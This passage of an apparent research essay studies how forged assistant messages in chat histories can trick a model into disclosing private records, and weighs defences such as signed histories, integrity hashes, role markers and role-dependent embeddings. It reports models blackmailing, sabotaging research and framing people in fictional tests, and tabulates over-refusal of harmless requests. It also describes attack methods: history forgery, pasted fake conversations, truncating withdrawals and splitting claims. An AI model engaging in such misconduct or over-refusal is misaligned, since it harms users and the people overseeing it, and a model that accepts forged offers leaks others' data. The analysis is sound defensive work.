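A model trained on withdrawn offers could get better only at those conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers generated about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well and trained the model on them, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

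When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not improve results in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common.

In another approach, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This matched the best result on the original tests with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model did better on the broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19%.

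The reasons in these examples were explanations to the user, much like the accounts people give when they refuse. The sentence about privacy in the library reply may therefore be useful in training as well as polite. Developers could also write conversations in which users ask for advice about promises. For example, a hotel receptionist might say that a colleague has promised to tell one guest another's room number. The assistant could advise the receptionist to apologise, explain that the hotel protects its guests' privacy, and offer to pass on a message.

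Whether this broader training is necessary depends on the cause of compliance pressure. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak. Training on examples of withdrawn offers may be enough if models comply only because a bare "yes" contains nothing to refuse. But those examples would fix only part of the problem if models treat almost anything in their history as a guide to what is allowed.

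Developers could check whether the training generalizes by training on offers in libraries and hotels, then testing the model in schools and on histories that contain no offers, such as Rodríguez Salgado's logs of harmful actions. They would have to keep the seven versions of the library chat out of the training data. Some training examples should also give the assistant tools, such as one for looking up loans. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions to training conversations helped even though the model never needed the tools.

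### What the changes could cost

Training a model to refuse more of what it should refuse often makes it refuse harmless requests too:

| Method and model | Effect on safety | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-turn attacks succeed 27% of the time, down from 60% | Refuses 17%, up from 5% |
| The same method with a different setting | Multi-turn attacks succeed 31% of the time | Refuses 12% |
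| Peng and colleagues, DSLlama-8B | Gives safe replies 99% of the time after planted unsafe reasoning, up from 45% | Helpfulness score of 92, up from 90 |
| Irpan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | One set of attacks succeeds 3% of the time, down from 68% | Answers 76%, substantially fewer than before |
| Sel and colleagues, five open models | Harmful requests succeed 1–2% of the time, down from 24–28% | Not tested |

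The harmless prompts in these tests were written to resemble harmful ones, so the rates overstate how often an ordinary user would get a needless refusal. Irpan and colleagues also left out the examples that developers normally use to prevent such refusals, and they expect that adding those examples would help.

Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics can miss this side effect. Sel and colleagues report that their models did about as well on such tests as before, but the method by Li and colleagues lowered Llama's score on a knowledge test by only 1.1 points while tripling its needless refusals. Developers should therefore measure how often the model follows through on permissible offers before and after training. Because most accepted offers are genuine, even a small increase in broken promises could outnumber the disclosures prevented. Some broken promises would matter, such as when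 a patron accepts an offer to renew books due that day and closes the chat without reading the reply.

A model that learns to discount its earlier messages may also lose some of the continuity that people rely on. It might ask for details it already has, or reopen a question the user thought was settled. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could teach models to ignore too much of their input.

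Example dialogues are especially vulnerable because a developer deliberately writes the assistant's part in them. The training data should include such dialogues and reward the model for following their format and tone, even when one of them contains a bad offer. If a library's sample messages are in pirate dialect and one of them offers to reveal what a neighbour has borrowed, the assistant should keep the dialect but refuse to share that information.

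## What would chat templates and interfaces need to change?

Training can teach a model to withdraw a bad offer, but the model also needs better information about where an offer came from. A role marker shows only how the sender labelled the text, so the interface would have to establish who wrote each message and give the model this information in a form that affects it.

There are several ways to do this:

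| Change | Who could no longer pass off a forged offer as genuine | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The library keeps the history on its own server | Patrons | The library, which has to store it |
| The provider keeps the history and accepts no other | Patrons and the library's developers | The provider, and patrons who lose some privacy |
| The provider signs each reply | Patrons and the library's developers | Developers who need to edit old messages |
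| The template marks assistant text that the provider can't verify | Patrons and developers, if the model takes notice of the marker | The provider, which has to train the model |
| The provider refuses all assistant text from clients | Patrons and the library's developers | Developers and researchers who write such text for good reasons |

### Keeping the history on a server

Patrons can forge the assistant's messages if the chat history is stored in their browser and the library's program forwards whatever the browser sends. This weakness seems to be common. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a study of 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight sent histories without protecting them from changes. Forged histories made prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model reads, three to eight times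 as successful.

The library doesn't need the provider's help to stop patrons from rewriting the conversation history. It can store the conversation and accept only new messages from the browser, though its own developers could still rewrite the history.

To stop developers too, the provider has to hold the conversation history. In late 2026, the main providers offer this but don't require it. Anthropic introduced message threads on 2 November 2026, and they are still in beta, according to its *Release notes*. OpenAI can store conversations, but its October 2026 documentation also shows developers how to send earlier messages themselves. Google's newer interface for Gemini stores the history by default, but according to Google's 2026 guide, *Interactions API*, developers can turn storage off and the older interface is "fully supported".

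Storage creates a privacy risk for a library that promises to keep people's borrowing private. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default and sets no such limit on items in its conversation objects. Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use, but the thread expires after five minutes without a request. If a patron pauses for longer than that, the library's program may have to send the whole conversation again, which brings back the original problem. Storage doesn't necessarily save money either, since OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses.

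### Signing each reply

Russinovich and Salem suggest that providers could instead sign conversation histories with a secret key. The history could then stay with the client. For the library assistant, signing might work like this:

1. The model writes a reply, and the provider uses its secret key to calculate a short code, or tag, from the reply and everything before it.
2. The provider sends the reply and the tag to the library's program, which stores both.
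3. When the patron writes again, the program sends back the whole conversation with its tags.
4. The provider recalculates each tag from the text it has received and compares the result with the tag that came with it.

The calculation is:

tag = MAC(key, earlier conversation + reply)

MAC stands for message authentication code. Changing even one letter of the text almost certainly changes the tag, and nobody can feasibly compute the new tag without the key. A forged offer would therefore arrive with no tag or the wrong one.

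The tag must cover the earlier conversation as well as the reply. Suppose a patron asks about their own loans and the assistant replies, "Shall I bring up that record?" If the tag covered only this reply, the patron could move it into a conversation about the neighbour's loans, where it would pass as a genuine offer to show the neighbour's record. The tag should also cover the system message. Otherwise, a developer could get an offer under permissive instructions and then replace them with strict ones.

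The provider also has to decide what to do when a check fails. Rejecting the request is the safest choice, but it would interrupt a patron's chat if a harmless edit caused the failure. Deleting the unverified message would leave "yes, please" with nothing to refer to. The provider could also keep the message and mark it as unverified, or the library's program could restore the last version that passed.

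Signatures wouldn't stop someone from cutting off the end of a conversation. If the assistant makes a bad offer and then withdraws it, a client could delete the withdrawal and ask for a new reply to "yes, please". All the remaining tags would still be correct. The client could also repeat the request until the model disclosed the record.

Apps cut histories in the same way when a user asks for a different answer, so a provider can't simply forbid cutting them. *VCT* (2026), which proposes a system for verifying chat records, treats each alternative answer as the start of a new branch. The system links hashes, which are short codes that change when the text changes, in a chain along each branch. It then combines the last hash of every branch into a single code for the conversation. Deleting a branch would change that code, but the provider would still have to store the latest code for each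 conversation to notice the deletion.

Signing would burden developers most. If they shortened a long conversation by summarising it, the summary would have no valid tag. Replies from another company's model would also lack one. Providers can avoid the first problem by writing the summaries themselves, as Anthropic already does in a beta feature.

A watermark would need no tags, because it is usually a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 has carried one on some platforms since 3 November 2026. But an offer is only a sentence or two, which is probably too short for reliable detection, and a watermark wouldn't show which conversation the offer came from.

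### The checks that exist now

Anthropic already checks some of the conversation histories that developers send back, to protect Claude's reasoning. As of 5 December 2026, the check binds each thinking block to the system message, the tools and every earlier message. If a developer changes any of these and sends the block back, Anthropic returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the block and continues. The check has covered every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since their launch on 9 November. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

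This check could catch someone who inserted an offer into a real conversation and left Claude's later thinking blocks in place. But if the developer had chosen to have blocks that fail the check removed, Claude would lose its earlier reasoning and still see the forged offer. A history invented from scratch would have no thinking blocks to check. In late November 2026, Anthropic still explicitly allowed "synthetic assistant messages".

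Google's checks leave a similar gap. Gemini 3 models return encrypted signatures that preserve their reasoning between requests. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, as of August 2026, developers must send back the signatures for any tool calls the model has made since the user's latest message. The interface doesn't enforce this for ordinary text, so a forged offer needs no signature. Google also documents a way to skip the check for tool calls, partly so that developers can import conversations from other models.

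Anthropic's newer models reject prefills. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that accepted them, was due to retire from the company's own interface on 30 November 2026.

A similar ban on complete assistant messages would stop developers from forging turns, but it would also prevent legitimate uses. Developers could put an example dialogue in a system message instead, but models can mistake it for the real conversation history. Providers could exempt approved researchers, though the ban would still apply to small developers who want to write a pirate greeting.

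### What an integrity check can prove

Giovanny and colleagues analysed what different checks can detect when an attacker changes the stored history, supplies a false document, or puts an instruction in the current message. To check the stored history, they had the app calculate a hash of the conversation after each turn and store it separately. Before the next turn, the app calculates the hash again. If the two hashes differ, it restores the last clean version of the conversation.

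Giovanny and colleagues' coverage theorem states that this check catches changes to the stored history and never flags an unchanged history. A separate check catches documents with false or missing origin records. Neither check covers instructions in the current message, and Giovanny and colleagues argue less formally that no check outside the model can detect all of those instructions without also flagging innocent messages.

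Much of the theorem follows from the definitions, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They define a history attack as one that requires changing the history, so a check that detects every change will detect it. The theorem is more useful for identifying what each check leaves out. It also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the stored hash.

Giovanny and colleagues tested the check in 15-turn conversations, altering the stored history at the fifth turn, for example by attributing a false statement to the model. The check detected all 126 alterations on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini, and it flagged none of 600 conversations with an unaltered history. The identical results are expected because the check doesn't involve the model. But when the attacker also replaced the stored hash, the check detected none of 20 alterations. This method therefore can't protect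 against the library's developers if the library's own program stores the hash.

Perfect detection also made little difference to what the models did. With the check, the share of Gemini's replies that accepted the planted claims fell from 0.1% to 0.0% for one type of alteration and from 3.6% to 0.4% for the other. On GLM-4.5-Air, one rate fell from 5.6% to 4.7% and the other went from 2.5% to 2.7%. The user's next question also contained the false claim, so restoring the history didn't remove it completely.

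These were false facts rather than offers, so the low rates don't show how often the same models would honour a forged offer. The check had more effect on cases from a benchmark of poisoned agent memory, where acceptance fell from 27 of 35 cases to 13.

The check was supposed to add less than 5% to the median response time, but responses took 11.6% longer on Gemini and 13.8% longer on GLM. Calculating a hash takes only microseconds, so most of the delay probably came from something else, such as variation in the providers' response times.

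Looking for suspicious wording is a poor substitute. In the same tests, four standard defences against prompt injection detected only 10% of the altered histories and flagged 35% to 50% of benign conversations.

### A marker for text that nobody has verified

A provider could let the model read assistant messages that the provider can't verify, using a template that marks them differently from verified replies. Training would teach the model to follow the format and tone of these client-supplied messages without treating them as evidence of what it may disclose. A library could then still use a pirate greeting to set the model's tone. No major provider appears to offer a separate marker for client-supplied assistant text.

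Developers can approximate one with a system message. As of November 2026, several recent Claude models accept system messages partway through a conversation and give them the same authority as the opening instructions. If a patron's browser restores an old chat, the library's program could add a system message saying it can't confirm who wrote the assistant's earlier messages.

However, the role-probe experiments suggest that a forged offer in the assistant's usual style might affect the model in the same way, whatever its marker. But models don't ignore markers entirely. In a study that Giovanny and colleagues cite, fake role markers inside tool output raised the success rate of attacks on AI agents from about 5% to 32%. A new marker would therefore have to be impossible for users to imitate by typing.

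### Building the role into every token

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) explains why information about a text's source is so easily lost. A model receives the developer's trusted instructions and the untrusted text that follows as one sequence. It uses the same function to convert every token in that sequence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "loans" therefore gets the same embedding in the library's privacy rule as in a patron's message. The model has to infer the source from the surrounding text, including the role markers.

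One solution is to make the embedding depend on the role. In the simplest version, the model adds a fixed list of numbers, called a segment embedding, to every token with a given role:

embedding = E(token) + v(role)

A marker appears only at the edges of a message, while a segment embedding affects every word in it. The word "loans" would have different embeddings in a verified reply and in unverified assistant text, even if the sentences were identical.

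*ASIDE* (2025) uses a related method to separate instructions from data, such as a document that the model has to summarise. Each token has two possible embeddings, one for instructions and one for data, which lie in different parts of the embedding space so that later layers can tell them apart. Typing a fake marker into the document doesn't turn data into instructions. Developers can convert an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

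An assistant's earlier message doesn't clearly count as either instructions or data. It contains no instructions, but the model needs it to interpret "yes, please". Developers would need at least one more category for unverified assistant text. The interface would also have to assign the categories correctly, and *ASIDE* doesn't address the harder case of a general chatbot that has to infer them as it runs. If the interface labeled a forged offer as a genuine reply, the model might give it even more weight than before.

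The clearest results come from a simpler form of separation. Giovanny and colleagues report that StruQ, a 2024 method that keeps instructions and data in separate channels, reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 96% to 0%. In this attack, the planted text makes it look as if the model has finished its task and then gives it another, so it resembles a fabricated turn.

Giovanny and colleagues tested a StruQ-inspired filter that removes false instruction markers and presents the rest as data. Models accepted the planted claim in at most 1.2% of replies. But when they rewrote the claim as a plain statement of fact, Gemini accepted it in 49.5% of replies with the filter and 48.6% without. A forged offer in the assistant's ordinary style has no such markers either, so this kind of filter would probably miss it. A role-dependent embedding wouldn't have this weakness, as long as the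 interface could identify who wrote the offer.

### Which messages have authority

Even a model that recognises the source of every message needs rules for resolving conflicts between messages. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an "instruction hierarchy", in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's and a user's outrank text from tools. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's later version, the chain of command, which assigns an authority level to every instruction and policy.

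Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a forged offer has no authority, but the user's acceptance of it has some. OpenAI expects the model to follow users' instructions unless something with higher authority forbids it or the request falls into a category that requires a refusal or a safer answer. This gives the right result when a patron accepts an offer to renew books, because "yes, please" is an instruction that no rule forbids.

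Priority rules help less when the library has only told the assistant to be careful with patrons' information. The forged offer still can't instruct the model, but it may lead the model to believe that the library allows the disclosure. Priority rules don't address that belief because they only settle which instruction to follow. OpenAI would also need to state that an earlier offer is weak evidence of what the developer allows.

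The wording of a new marker matters for the same reason. If it labeled a message "supplied by the developer", the model might treat the offer as approved by the library. "Unverified" would be safer, and more accurate when the library's program has only forwarded what a patron's browser sent.

### Limits of authentication

A user who can't change the history can still paste a fake conversation into a message. Because the user did send that message, it passes every check on the history. In the tests by Giovanny and colleagues, the hash check detected none of 20 attacks that put the false claim in the current message instead of the stored history. Attackers can also split a claim into innocent-looking pieces. None of the three types of check flagged any of 120 conversations built from such pieces or from forged reasoning. When the researchers split a claim into ten pieces, Gemini accepted it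 in 34% of replies.

Authentication also depends on who runs the model. Anyone with an open model's weights controls the template and the program around it, so they can mark a forged offer as verified or remove the check. Russinovich and Salem think this weakness is hard to fix completely unless developers redesign the model's input to handle signatures. Even then, someone with the weights could retrain the model to ignore the signatures. A library that runs an open model on its own server can still protect itself from patrons, because they don't control the template.

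A more basic limit is that these checks can't catch the assistant's own mistakes. If the model did offer to show the neighbour's record, the message has a valid signature, the stored history is accurate, and the marker correctly identifies the assistant. Giovanny and colleagues prove a version of this point, showing that a matching hash confirms that the text is what the system stored but not that it is right.

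In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, a perfect check would remove every forged offer but leave the 95 genuine offers of something forbidden. A model that judged permission only by whether an offer was genuine would trust those 95 as much as the 1,000 permissible ones.
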